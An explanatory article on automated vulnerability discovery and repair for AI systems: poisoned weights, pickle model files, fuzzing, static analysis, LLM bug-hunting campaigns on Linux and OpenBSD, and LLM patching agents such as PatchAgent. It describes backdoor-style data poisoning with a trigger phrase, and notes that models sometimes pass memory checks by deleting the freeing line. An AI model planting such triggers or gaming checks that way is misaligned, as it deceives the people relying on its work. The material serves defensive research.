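# Finding and repairing security flaws in AI models and their code automatically

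## The parts of an AI system that can be insecure, and what counts as a repair

In automated vulnerability repair, programs remove security flaws from other programs, and people check the fixes instead of writing them. Researchers developed it for ordinary software, mostly in C, C++ and Java, where the flaw is in the source code and a fix often changes only a few lines. AI systems contain a lot of this kind of code. They also contain a trained model, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and a flaw in those numbers needs a different kind of fix.

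A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The CVE Program's *Terminology* gives a narrower official definition: an exploitable flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The broader definition covers a fault in trained weights, but whether the official one does is open to argument.

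### A chatbot in four parts

A shop's engineers might build a customer-service chatbot by downloading a language model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and connecting it to the shop's order database. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model writes a database query, the shop's program runs the query, and the model turns the result into a reply. Four parts of this system can be insecure: the model's weights, the file that stores them, the libraries that load and run them, and the application code around them.

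The weights are the numbers that training produced. Someone with access to the training data may have poisoned it by planting examples that teach the model to misbehave on cue. The chatbot then answers normally until a message contains some odd phrase, when it ignores the shop's rules even though no line of code is wrong. In *Cybersecurity for AI-Augmented Systems*, CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists poisoning and adversarial attacks (inputs that an attacker has altered so the model gets them wrong) among the vulnerabilities that AI components add to a system. It says that traditional security testing tools fall short on both.

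The model file can be insecure because some formats store instructions as well as numbers. *DITTO* (2026) divides the formats into data-based and code-based ones. SafeTensors, a data-based format, stores only the weight values. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is code-based. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that a small virtual machine runs to rebuild the model in memory, a process called deserialization. These instructions can import and call Python functions, so an attacker can add a call to `os.system`, which runs a shell command. The command then runs on the shop's server while the model is loading, before any customer has typed anything. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 44.9% still contained pickle models in March 2025.

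Libraries have the same flaws as any shared code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites CVE-2025-5197, a bug in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. The bug is in ordinary parsing or conversion code and lets an attacker exhaust a machine's resources, so a chatbot on that machine would slow down or stop answering.

The application code is the part the shop's own engineers wrote. Suppose it passes the model's query straight to the database. A customer asks for every order placed that day, the model writes a valid query, and the application returns other people's addresses. Ma and colleagues call this an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability, meaning that an attacker can exploit it only through something a language model outputs or decides. They reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components and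 found 41 such cases, 7 of them involving generated queries. Another 75, including the Transformers bug, affected software built around language models but could be exploited without any action by the model.

By that count, most recorded flaws in AI software are conventional, and tools for repairing conventional code apply to them. But the count is unlikely to include poisoned weights, because the records came from databases of software vulnerabilities.

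The parts are not always clearly separate. Ma and colleagues also describe CVE-2024-11394, in which a crafted model file makes the Transformers library run an attacker's code. An engineer could deal with this by switching to a safer file format or changing the library.

### The vocabulary of finding and fixing

Suppose the library that reads the chatbot's model file is partly written in C. Its parser reads each layer's name from the file and passes it to another function, which copies it into a 64-byte buffer. Neither function checks the name's length, so an 80-byte name overwrites whatever is next to the buffer in memory.

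The missing check is a weakness, a type of mistake that occurs in many products. The MITRE Corporation's CWE list gives each type a number; path traversal, where an attacker steers a program to files outside the permitted folder, is CWE-22. A CVE number identifies one publicly known vulnerability. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, one type of weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. *Using Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Repairing C Vulnerabilities* (Chen, Kommrusch and Monperrus, 2019) describes two vulnerabilities of the same type in the Linux kernel, seven years apart, CVE-2009-4004 and CVE-2016-8658. The developers fixed both by adding a boundary check. For CVE-2009-4004, they changed `if (!bank_num)` to `if (!bank_num || bank_num >= KVM_MAX_MCE_BANKS)`. A patch is a change like this one, made to source code to remove a vulnerability.

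Engineers can find the layer-name bug in two broad ways. Static analysis searches the code without running it, for instance for copies into a fixed space with no length check. Fuzzing runs the program on many generated files until one makes it fail. Overwritten memory often does no visible damage at first, so engineers usually fuzz with a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program when it misuses memory or breaks some other checked rule. The sanitizer's report includes the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program stopped. The file with the 80-byte name is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it. Some sources call it a proof of vulnerability.

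In this example the program stops in the copying function. The root cause, the place and reason it first went wrong, is in the parser, which accepted a name longer than the format allows. In large programs the root cause can be far from where the program stops.

A regression test checks that something which used to work still does, such as loading a valid file with twelve layers. Refactoring is restructuring code while keeping its intended behaviour. For example, an engineer might remove a whole type of bug by replacing every unchecked copy in the library with a call to one checked function. A specification states precisely which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Much of the recent work uses agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes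 the current state, picks an action such as running a scanner or writing a patch, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing the next step.

### The repair problem for code

Let $P$ be the vulnerable program, $T$ a finite set of tests and $x$ the PoC. The task is to find a changed program $P'$ such that

$$\forall t \in T:\ \mathrm{pass}(P,t) \Rightarrow \mathrm{pass}(P',t), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\,\mathrm{exploit}(P',x).$$

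A change counts as a repair if every test that passed before it still passes and the proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) no longer works. In *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025) split the work into locating the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it. They also point out that vulnerability repair has little evidence to go on, because it typically starts from a single exploit, whereas general bug repair typically has a test suite to guide it.

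Both conditions are easy to satisfy badly. A patch to the parser that rejects names of exactly 80 bytes defeats the PoC and passes every test, and a file with an 81-byte name still overwrites memory. A patch that stops reading layer names altogether also succeeds, provided that no test looks at a name. What the engineer wants is a statement about all inputs. If $A$ is the set of all inputs that exploit the flaw, $L$ the set of legitimate inputs, and $S(l)$ the outputs that the specification allows for $l$, then a correct patch satisfies

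$$\forall a \in A:\ \neg\,\mathrm{exploit}(P',a), \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall l \in L:\ P'(l) \in S(l).$$

The PoC is one member of $A$, and the tests usually sample a small part of $L$. For most software, nobody has written $S$ down.

A patch is plausible if it passes the automatic checks, and correct if it removes the root cause and keeps the intended behaviour. *PatchIsland* (2026) lists the usual checks as compiling the program, replaying the exploit and running the tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes replay checks as "complete but not sound", meaning that a correct patch will pass them but a wrong one may too. *P2Patch* (2026) reports an experiment on 101 known C, C++ and Java vulnerabilities in which an automated attacker got past already accepted patches in 41% of runs. Correct patches can also fail the checks. *Patch correctness in automated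 program repair*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), notes that a test may depend on an interface or message specific to the developers' own fix, and then it fails a patch that solves the problem differently.

### The repair problem for weights

A trained model is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights. Given a set of inputs $X$ and, for each input $x$ in it, a set $\Phi(x)$ of allowed outputs, the task is to find new weights $\theta'$ such that

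$$\forall x \in X:\ f_{\theta'}(x) \in \Phi(x),$$

usually while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

For example, suppose a small filter in front of the chatbot gives each message the score $0.9a - 1.2b$, where $a$ is 1 if the message contains a database command and $b$ is 1 if it contains a certain trigger word. The filter blocks messages that score above 0.5. A command alone scores 0.9 and is blocked, but a command with the trigger word scores −0.3 and gets through, as a poisoner would want. The specification requires the filter to block every message with a command and no others. The weight on the trigger word, $w_b$, must therefore satisfy $0.9 + w_b > 0.5$, or $w_b > -0.4$. Changing it from −1.2 to −0.39 is enough. Checking all four possible inputs, which now score 0, −0.39, 0.9 and 0.51, proves the repair correct.

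In a real model, each weight affects a vast number of outputs, so a change that corrects one answer can spoil others, and the root cause may not be a single weight. The specification is also harder to obtain. If $X$ is a finite list of examples, the repair has the same weakness as a patch that only has to pass tests. If $X$ is a whole region of possible inputs, someone has to prove the property for every point in it.

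### How the field developed

The older methods did not learn from data. In template repair, an expert writes a standard fix for a recurring flaw, such as replacing an unsafe copying function with a safer one, and a tool applies it wherever the pattern fits. Constraint methods derive a condition that the patch must enforce (for example, that the source string is no longer than its destination) and use a solver to build code that enforces it. The best-known search method, GenProg, mutates the program and inserts fragments from elsewhere in it, on the theory that a program that gets something wrong in one place probably gets it right in another. It stops when a variant passes all the tests, but a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual review of 84 patches from test-driven repair tools, including a Java version of GenProg,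 in which 11 were judged correct.

In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked one another's software and patched their own without human help. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page, over 100 teams started the competition, and judges scored the finalists on protecting hosts, scanning the network for vulnerabilities and keeping the software working. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, came first in the preliminary results, according to DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). The contest showed that the full cycle of attack and repair could run at machine speed, but *ATLANTIS* (2025) notes that it used simplified programs in a controlled testbed.

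Three years later Chen and colleagues treated repair as translation. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model, the kind used to translate English into French, on pairs of C functions from before and after a bug fix, drawn from 910,000 GitHub commits. The best model completely fixed 14 of 630 known vulnerabilities in four projects, including the Linux kernel and OpenSSL. A function counted as fixed if any of the model's 50 best guesses matched the human patch, which would be an unusual test today. This test misses valid fixes that differ from the human patch. It also overstates the model's usefulness, because a user without that patch would not know which of the 50 guesses to pick.

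Since then, language-model agents have taken over most of this work. DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025 with seven autonomous systems searching and patching real open-source code, all using language models to write the patches. Such agents still produce plausible but incorrect patches. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park et al., 2026) reports a later test of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the contest's vulnerabilities, using a model close to those available at the time of the contest. Experts reviewed the 53 patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 were wrong. Discovery has also become much faster. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities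 on its own, some in code decades old.

Most of this history concerns code alone. One effort to pursue the security of models and of code together is Sec4AI4Sec, an EU-funded project that began in October 2023 and whose partners, according to CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence meets cybersecurity*, include five universities as well as Airbus, SAP and Thales. CORDIS lists seven objectives:

- certification methods for AI components
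- benchmarks for AI-driven tools and models
- tests of models' robustness and fairness
- monitoring and correction of AI systems while they run
- fewer false alarms from vulnerability detectors
- AI that creates, validates and recommends patches
- trials in 5G networks, aviation and third-party software assessment

The list includes writing fixes for code, but for models it includes testing and monitoring, with no objective to repair the weights.

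## Finding vulnerabilities in code and confirming that they are real

The layer-name bug in the chatbot's model-file library comes down to one short C function:

```c
char *copy_name(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char *name = malloc(64);
    memcpy(name, src, len);   /* nothing checks that len <= 64 */
    return name;
}
```

A parser reserves 64 bytes with `malloc`, then copies `len` bytes into them with `memcpy` without checking that they fit. It reads `len` from the model file, so whoever made the file chooses the value. An engineer could find the missing check by static analysis, by fuzzing, or by having a language model read the code. All three methods work on a bug this simple. On harder bugs, each misses flaws that another would catch, and they differ a lot in how many false alarms they raise.

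### Static analysis

A static analyser traces where each value in source code comes from and where it goes. It then looks for paths from data that an outsider controls to operations that are dangerous when the data is wrong. In this library, it would start at the line where the parser reads the length, follow the value into `copy_name`, and reach `memcpy` without finding any comparison with 64. It would then print a warning with the line number. The analyser covers rarely used functions as well as frequently used ones.

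Suppose the parser did reject names longer than 64 bytes before calling `copy_name`. The function would then be safe without any change to its code, but an analyser that examines one function at a time would still warn about it. Better analysers follow calls from file to file, but they can't always tell whether the code is safe if the program chooses which function to call while running, or if the limit depends on arithmetic they can't work out. The tool's designers must then choose between warning anyway, which produces false alarms, and not warning, which misses real bugs. Other warnings are correct but matter little. For example, `copy_name` never checks whether `malloc` failed, but an attacker could rarely use that to do more than crash the program.

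Static analysis suits checks that must be quick and broad, such as those run on every change a developer submits. It is also good at finding more copies of a mistake that engineers already understand. It takes little compute to run, and most of the work is reading the warnings.

### Fuzzing with a sanitizer

To fuzz the library, an engineer writes a harness, a small program that passes bytes to the parser as though they came from a model file. The engineer compiles the harness and the library with AddressSanitizer, which puts a strip of forbidden memory around each block that the program reserves and checks every read and write. The fuzzer starts with a few valid model files, changes some bytes in one, and runs the parser on the result. If the altered file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further.

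Eventually the fuzzer changes a length from 12 to 80. `memcpy` then writes past the 64th byte into the forbidden strip, and the sanitizer stops the program and prints the crash stack, which shows that the parser called `copy_name`, which called `memcpy`. The altered file is a PoC, so the finding comes with evidence. False alarms are few and often come from the harness, for instance when it calls `copy_name` directly with a length that the real parser would never pass.

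Fuzzing gives no information about code that the generated files never reach. Suppose each model file ends with a 32-bit checksum and the parser rejects any file whose checksum is wrong. A randomly altered file has about one chance in $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, of matching its checksum. At 10,000 files a second, the fuzzer would need about five days on average to get one altered file past the check. Engineers usually switch checksums off in the harness, but they have to know that the checksum is there.

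*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily for years. The flaw appears only when a single frame contains tens of thousands of slices, while frames in ordinary video have a handful. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a refactoring in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Anthropic's model found it by reading the code. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, fuzzing alone found 34 of 63 planted flaws.

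Fuzzing is the first choice for C and C++ code that reads untrusted files or network traffic. Building the harnesses has taken more effort than running the fuzzer, but language models are reducing that effort. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used a language model to build a fuzzing setup with dozens of entry points in less than a day. They estimated that doing this by hand would take at least several weeks.

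### Reading by a language model

An agent given the same library might open `copy_name`, notice that nothing limits `len`, and search for the function's callers. It would see that the parser takes the length from the file, and might look up the longest name the format's documentation permits. To test its suspicion, the agent would then write a model file with an 80-byte name and run the parser on it under the sanitizer.

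A fuzzer would have found this bug faster than the agent did. Reading code is more useful for finding logic flaws. Suppose the shop's application has a function that takes an order number and returns the order without checking that it belongs to the person asking. The function doesn't misuse memory, so a sanitizer won't flag it, and it contains no call that a general-purpose analyser would treat as dangerous. An agent that has read the shop's rule that customers may see only their own orders can notice the missing check. Confirming the flaw also takes a different kind of test, in which one customer requests another's order and receives it.

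OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that first analyses the whole code repository and writes a threat model, an account of what the project has to protect and from whom. It then looks for flaws by reading code, writing tests and running them, without relying on fuzzing.

Program size has been one limit on models' ability to find vulnerabilities. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan recounts how OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code by reading it, without using tools. Heelan thought o3 had a reasonable chance of helping with problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines. Newer agents search far larger programs, mostly by dividing them into pieces. The other limit is false alarms, since a model can convincingly describe a bug that doesn't exist. OpenAI acknowledges that even its strongest models produce many false positives.

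Most recent systems require the model to prove that the flaws it reports are real. A developer who had committed faulty networking code to OpenBSD in 1998 later built a workflow to test whether ordinary models could find the bug again. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) gives the workflow's rule as "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution".

Teams also combine the methods. In one Trail of Bits project, agents took old CVE records, extracted the pattern behind each flaw and searched other programs for the same pattern. The results went through two automatic checks for false positives and a check for duplicates before an engineer reviewed what was left. In another project, engineers fuzzed several implementations of the same protocol and compared their outputs. If two programs produced different outputs for the same input, one of them might have a bug, even if neither crashed.

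### Confirming a finding

Maintainers of open-source projects have little time to read bug reports. Linux kernel maintainers call themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*. A report of a bug that does not exist can take as long to read as a report of a real one, so Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding by hand before sending it on.

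To confirm a vulnerability, the engineer or agent first compiles the exact version under suspicion, with the settings real users have, inside a container or virtual machine with no network connection. This takes machine time and, for older projects, requires finding missing dependencies. Without isolation, a working PoC could damage the engineer's own machine. If the version or settings are wrong, the team may report a bug that the developers have already fixed, or one in code that users never compile.

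Next comes reproducing the failure. The engineer runs the PoC on the unmodified program, and a valid file for comparison. If the 80-byte name stops the program inside `copy_name` and a 12-byte name doesn't, the suspicion was right. Some flaws depend on timing and appear only now and then, so one quiet run proves little. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

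$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A team needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 20 runs. Teams that skip reproduction forward false alarms, as well as proofs of concept that crash the program for a reason unrelated to the one in the report.

Merging duplicates is harder than it looks. A fuzzer may save hundreds of files that all overflow the same buffer, and tools usually group them by crash stack. Suppose the library has a second parser, for the names of a model's settings, which also calls `copy_name` without checking the length. Both bugs stop the program in the same function, so a tool that compares only the top of the stack will merge them. An engineer who then adds a check to the layer-name parser will leave the second parser vulnerable. A tool that compares whole stacks will keep the bugs separate, even though one check inside `copy_name` would fix both. The number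 of vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on where the fix goes.

A better test for duplicates is to apply a fix for one PoC and replay the others. Those that stop working probably trigger the same flaw. Each round requires a rebuild, and a fix that disables the parser would make every PoC look like a duplicate. If duplicates aren't merged, maintainers get repeated reports of the same flaw, but careless merging is worse because it removes a real flaw from the list.

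The last step is rating severity, which depends on who can reach the flaw and what they gain. The layer-name bug is minor for a company that loads one file from a publisher it trusts, but it would be urgent for a service that lets anyone upload a model. Language models are fairly good at these ratings. Carlini and colleagues had professional security contractors review 198 reports written by Mythos Preview. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Human review is slow and expensive, but without a usable rating, maintainers have to handle reports in the order they arrive.

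### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an automated version of this process on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 vulnerabilities with generated patches, at a cost of $1.2 million in model usage. All 948 allow local privilege escalation, meaning that someone with a limited account on a machine can become root, the administrator with full control. The figures for each stage come from Antipov (2026), *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*.

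| Stage | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scout agents | Chose the parts of the kernel most worth searching | 5,034 areas, 2.8 million lines |
| Analyst agents | Read those areas and listed suspected flaws | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Validation | Wrote test programs and ran them in virtual machines with memory-error detection | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Exploitability assessment | Tried to build a working attack from each reproduced flaw | 1,169 privilege-escalation exploits and 291 demonstrations of leaked information |
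| Merging | Removed repeated variants of the privilege-escalation exploits | 948 distinct vulnerabilities |
| Patch generation | Drafted fixes for people to review | Patches for all 948 |

The scouts picked out areas of code small enough for a model to read. These average about 560 lines each, well within the range that Heelan found practical for a much weaker model. But they cover only about 7% of the kernel, so the 948 are a minimum, and nobody knows how many flaws are in the other 93%.

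Validation took more than twice as long as the search and confirmed 1,724 candidates, or 74.7%. The agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm the other 584, so some of those may also be real. The 1,724 probably include some duplicates, because the step that merged them came later. That step removed 221 of the 1,169 exploits, or 19%.

The exploitability stage helps judge severity, since a flaw with a working attack deserves attention before one that only causes an error message. According to Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026), the agents tested their attacks against modern kernel defences. Whether an attack works still depends on the system's configuration. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that 21 of the 948 privilege-escalation exploits also worked in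 the restricted environment of kernelCTF, Google's contest for kernel exploits. That is about 2%, though contestants had managed only 26 there in all of 2026.

Two incidents show how confirmation can go wrong even when an attack succeeds. In an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful exploits gained root access through a different vulnerability from the one being tested. The machine ended in the expected state, so a check on the outcome alone would have passed all 200. An engineer who fixed the assigned flaw would then find that the exploit still worked, and might discard a good patch. OpenAI tightened the procedure afterwards. OpenNET describes the other incident, in which an agent traced a series of crashes to a bug in QEMU, the software that ran the isolated test machines. The agent added the bug to its findings, and a later agent built an exploit for it. Because the isolation software can itself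 be vulnerable, agents of this kind need more than one layer of isolation.

The October run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 root exploits. This covers model usage at every stage from search to patch generation, including work on unsuccessful candidates, but not the cost of human review. For comparison, contests such as Pwn2Own have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. The cost is also falling. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that a July run with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 166 such vulnerabilities for $513,690, or about $3,090 each. The October run found more than five times as many, even though the kernel had undergone three more months of repairs.

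By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, developers were already publicly discussing 299 of the 948, or 32%. They had merged fixes for 61 and prepared patches for another 43. Radar Digital points out that these numbers partly reflect the kernel developers' independent work. The 61 merged fixes are therefore weak evidence of how good OpenAI's patches were.

The published figures are little help in judging whether the patches are correct. The agents wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities, which some headlines overstated as OpenAI fixing nearly 1,000 flaws. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed fixes to the maintainers, starting with the most serious. Antipov, OpenNET and Radar Digital all describe human review, but none gives the number of patches that were correct or passed review unchanged. Although the 948 exploits are strong evidence that the flaws were real, there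 is no comparable evidence that the patches work, and some probably look right but are wrong.

### Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview

Seven months earlier, Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview used a simpler method. Carlini and colleagues put each program in a container with no internet access and had the model rate how likely each file was to contain an interesting bug, from 1 (such as a file of constants) to 5 (such as a file that parses data from the internet). They then started a separate agent on each file, partly so that hundreds of agents would not all find the same bug, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each agent read the code, ran the program to check suspected bugs, and wrote either a report with a PoC or a statement that it had found none. A final agent checked whether each report was real and important enough to pass on.

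The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them reliably. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had searched the Firefox browser for bugs, and all 112 that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real. That record would be hard to match for logic flaws, which no sanitizer can confirm.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old bug that let a remote attacker crash the machine, along with several dozen other problems. The APNIC workflow later searched for the same bug. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is the fair figure to use. That works out to a few hundred dollars per finding, compared with OpenAI's $1,280, but most of the OpenBSD findings did not come with a working attack, and the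 price did not include patches.

Fixing the vulnerabilities was much slower than finding them. Anthropic sent its most serious findings to human reviewers before telling maintainers, so that maintainers wouldn't get more reports than they could handle. When Anthropic published its results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

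## Writing a fix with a language model

Searching for flaws is easy to run in parallel, so the bottleneck is now verification, triage and patching, according to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026). A language model usually writes a patch in a loop. It looks for the root cause, drafts a change, runs the change through automatic checks and, if a check fails, tries again using the error output. Zhang and colleagues found some version of this loop in all seven systems that reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), although the systems differed widely in what they showed the model and how much freedom they gave it.

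### One bug taken through the loop

GPAC is an open-source program for processing audio and video. One of its flaws, CVE-2023-0841, is in the code that reads MP3 files. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2023-0841 Detail*, places the flaw in the function `mp3_dmx_process` and classes it as a heap-based buffer overflow, meaning that the program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running.

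Liu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *MEMREPAIR*, trace the overflow to a size calculation. An MP3 file can carry a tag with details such as the song's title. GPAC adds 10 to the tag's size, reserves that many bytes and later copies data into them. In simplified form, with shortened names:

```c
need = tag_size + 10;           /* can wrap around */
buf  = realloc(buf, need);
memcpy(buf + used, data, n);    /* nothing checks that n bytes still fit */
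```

Here `used` is the number of bytes already in the buffer and `n` is the number about to arrive.

A 32-bit unsigned integer can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295, and a larger result wraps around and starts again from zero. Suppose an attacker's file gives a tag size of 4,294,967,290. (The numbers in this example are only for illustration.) Then

$$(4{,}294{,}967{,}290 + 10) \bmod 2^{32} = 4.$$

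GPAC reserves 4 bytes. If the file then supplies 4,000 bytes of data, the copy writes 3,996 of them past the end.

**Analysing the root cause.** The agent starts from the sanitizer report, which gives the type of error, the line that failed, the crash stack and, for this kind of overflow, where the program reserved the block of memory. The report would show `memcpy` writing past a 4-byte block, but not why the block was so small, so the agent searches the code for the line that computes `need` and for other code that uses the buffer.

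Code search also supplies definitions that the model needs to write valid code. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) mentions an earlier trial on the web server Nginx. When one agent lacked two type definitions from elsewhere in the program, only 5 of its 20 patches compiled. With the definitions, 18 of 20 compiled.

A debugger also shows the values that variables had while the program ran. If the agent stops GPAC at `realloc`, it sees a tag size of over four billion and a requested size of 4, which makes the wraparound obvious. Four AIxCC finalists gave their agents a debugger or a record of which lines had run. Three showed the model the bytes of the PoC, which can help it connect a bad value to a field in the file. Two added advice for the type of weakness. For an integer overflow, this might be to check the operands before adding them and then follow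 the result to every place that uses it.

**Generating the patch.** Liu and colleagues describe what happened when OpenHands, a general coding agent, tried to fix this bug using the model DeepSeek-v3.2. Its patch dealt with the overflow at the allocation but left the copy unguarded. A guard of that kind might look like this:

```c
if (tag_size > UINT_MAX - 10) return error;
```

This guard rejects the attacker's file, because 4,294,967,290 is more than 4,294,967,285. For a file with an ordinary tag size of 1,000, the sum is 1,010, which doesn't wrap, so the guard accepts the file. But if the buffer already holds 700 bytes and another 400 arrive, the copy ends at byte 1,100, 90 bytes past the end of the buffer. The buffer is the right size for the number in the file, but nothing limits the copy to that size.

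The missing check belongs just before the copy:

```c
if (n > need - used) return error;
```

In the second file, 400 bytes arrive and there is room for 310, so the program stops. The check also catches the first file, where 4,000 bytes arrive and there is room for 4. Comparing `used + n` with `need` could miss an overflow, because the sum can wrap around if `n` is large enough. Liu and colleagues' own system, MemRepair, looks up past fixes before writing a new one. It added a check at the copy.

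**Validating the fix.** If the only PoC is the file with the huge tag size, the allocation guard passes all the usual checks. Testing against more PoCs helps, but each replay takes time, so most finalists checked drafts against a few PoCs and tried a larger set before submitting.

**Feeding the failure back.** After a failed check, the agent gets the failed patch along with the compiler's message, the new sanitizer report or the name of the broken test. It needs the failed patch because models tend to repeat themselves. *PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues) gives the example of a program that crashed when it tried to duplicate a missing piece of text. The model's patches stored a null pointer in place of the text, but another function later measured the text's length and would crash on a null pointer. The correct fix was to store an empty string. Starting again produced the same idea in different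 syntax, so the researchers put failed patches into the next prompt and told the model not to write anything similar.

**Removing duplicates.** According to *PatchIsland*, the winning team's system found duplicates by replaying crashes against its own patches. If an existing patch stopped a new crash, that crash needed no patch of its own. The system also tried each new patch on crashes still waiting for a patch and on those that older patches had fixed. If the new patch stopped every crash that an older one did, it replaced the older one.

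In the GPAC example, the check at the copy would stop both files from causing a crash and leave one patch. The allocation guard would stop only the first file, and the second would show up as a new crash. However, merging favours large patches that fix several unrelated flaws at once, and these are harder to review.

### PatchAgent and the help around the model

Yu and colleagues built PatchAgent to repair C and C++ programs. It starts from a PoC, a description of the flaw and a set of tests. The model has three tools, which show lines of a file, find where a name is defined, and validate a patch.

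They first tried a bare version of the agent on a bug in WASM3, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The program crashed in a function that used a bad pointer. The pointer was bad because an earlier function, `GetOpInfo`, had looked up a table entry without checking that it existed. `GetOpInfo` had already returned by the time of the crash, so it wasn't on the crash stack. The agent found the line that called `GetOpInfo` but didn't read the function itself. It guessed at a range check before the call, which failed validation, and made similar guesses on later runs. A human expert read `GetOpInfo`, noticed that the sanitizer report named the same table, and put the check in that function.

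The researchers added four kinds of help to make the agent behave more like the expert. To measure the effect of each, they removed them one at a time and ran GPT-4o on 75 vulnerabilities.

| Help removed | What it does | Repaired, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58 |
| Feedback on failed patches | Tells the model which ideas have already failed | 53 |
| Report clean-up | Strips memory addresses and other clutter from the sanitizer report, explains terms, suggests repairs | 48 |
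| Automatic look-ups | Fetches the definitions the model is likely to need next | 47 |
| Automatic correction | Fixes wrong line numbers in patches and widens the model's view of the code | 29 |

Automatic correction made the biggest difference. Without it, GPT-4o struggled even to write a patch in the right format. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so automatic correction may no longer matter most.

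On the full set of 178 vulnerabilities, the best single model, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 151, and Claude 3 Haiku repaired 128. Five models together repaired 164, or 92%. They fixed all 30 null-pointer and arithmetic bugs, 114 of 125 buffer overflows, and 20 of 23 bugs in which a program misuses memory it has already released. A successful repair cost $2.15 on average with Opus and $0.10 with Haiku. Running all five models cost $6.11. Validation took at least about three-quarters of the time.

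These are counts of plausible patches, and some were tested far more than others. One program had 35,062 functional tests and another had 2. Yu and colleagues added a check for memory leaks, because models sometimes "fixed" the use of released memory by deleting the line that released it. PatchAgent also wrote 33,336 patches that failed. Of these, 45% had syntax errors, 49% didn't stop the PoC, and 6% broke a functional test. The last figure is low partly because the functional tests ran only on patches that had passed every other check.

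Some evidence suggests that the tool works outside its benchmark. Using GPT-4 Turbo, it repaired 8 of 10 vulnerabilities disclosed after the model's training data ended. The team also sent ten patches to open-source projects, whose developers had merged seven by publication.

PatchAgent failed to fix one bug in WASM3, where adding a null check only produced a different error because the real mistake was in how the program cleaned up after several kinds of failure. It also failed on a bug in the programming language mruby. The faulty function was missing from the crash stack, and because the program chose that function while running, PatchAgent couldn't identify it by reading the source and had no debugger to find it another way.

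### Fixed workflow, free agent or several agents

PatchAgent lets the model choose what to read next. In a fixed workflow, a program extracts the functions named in the crash report, prompts the model to rewrite them, tests the result and repeats. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of workflow with three other designs. The first was a single agent with specialised tools for searching, editing and testing. The second used separate agents for finding context, diagnosing the cause, planning, patching, testing and reflecting on failures. The third was Claude Code, which can also write and run its own scripts.

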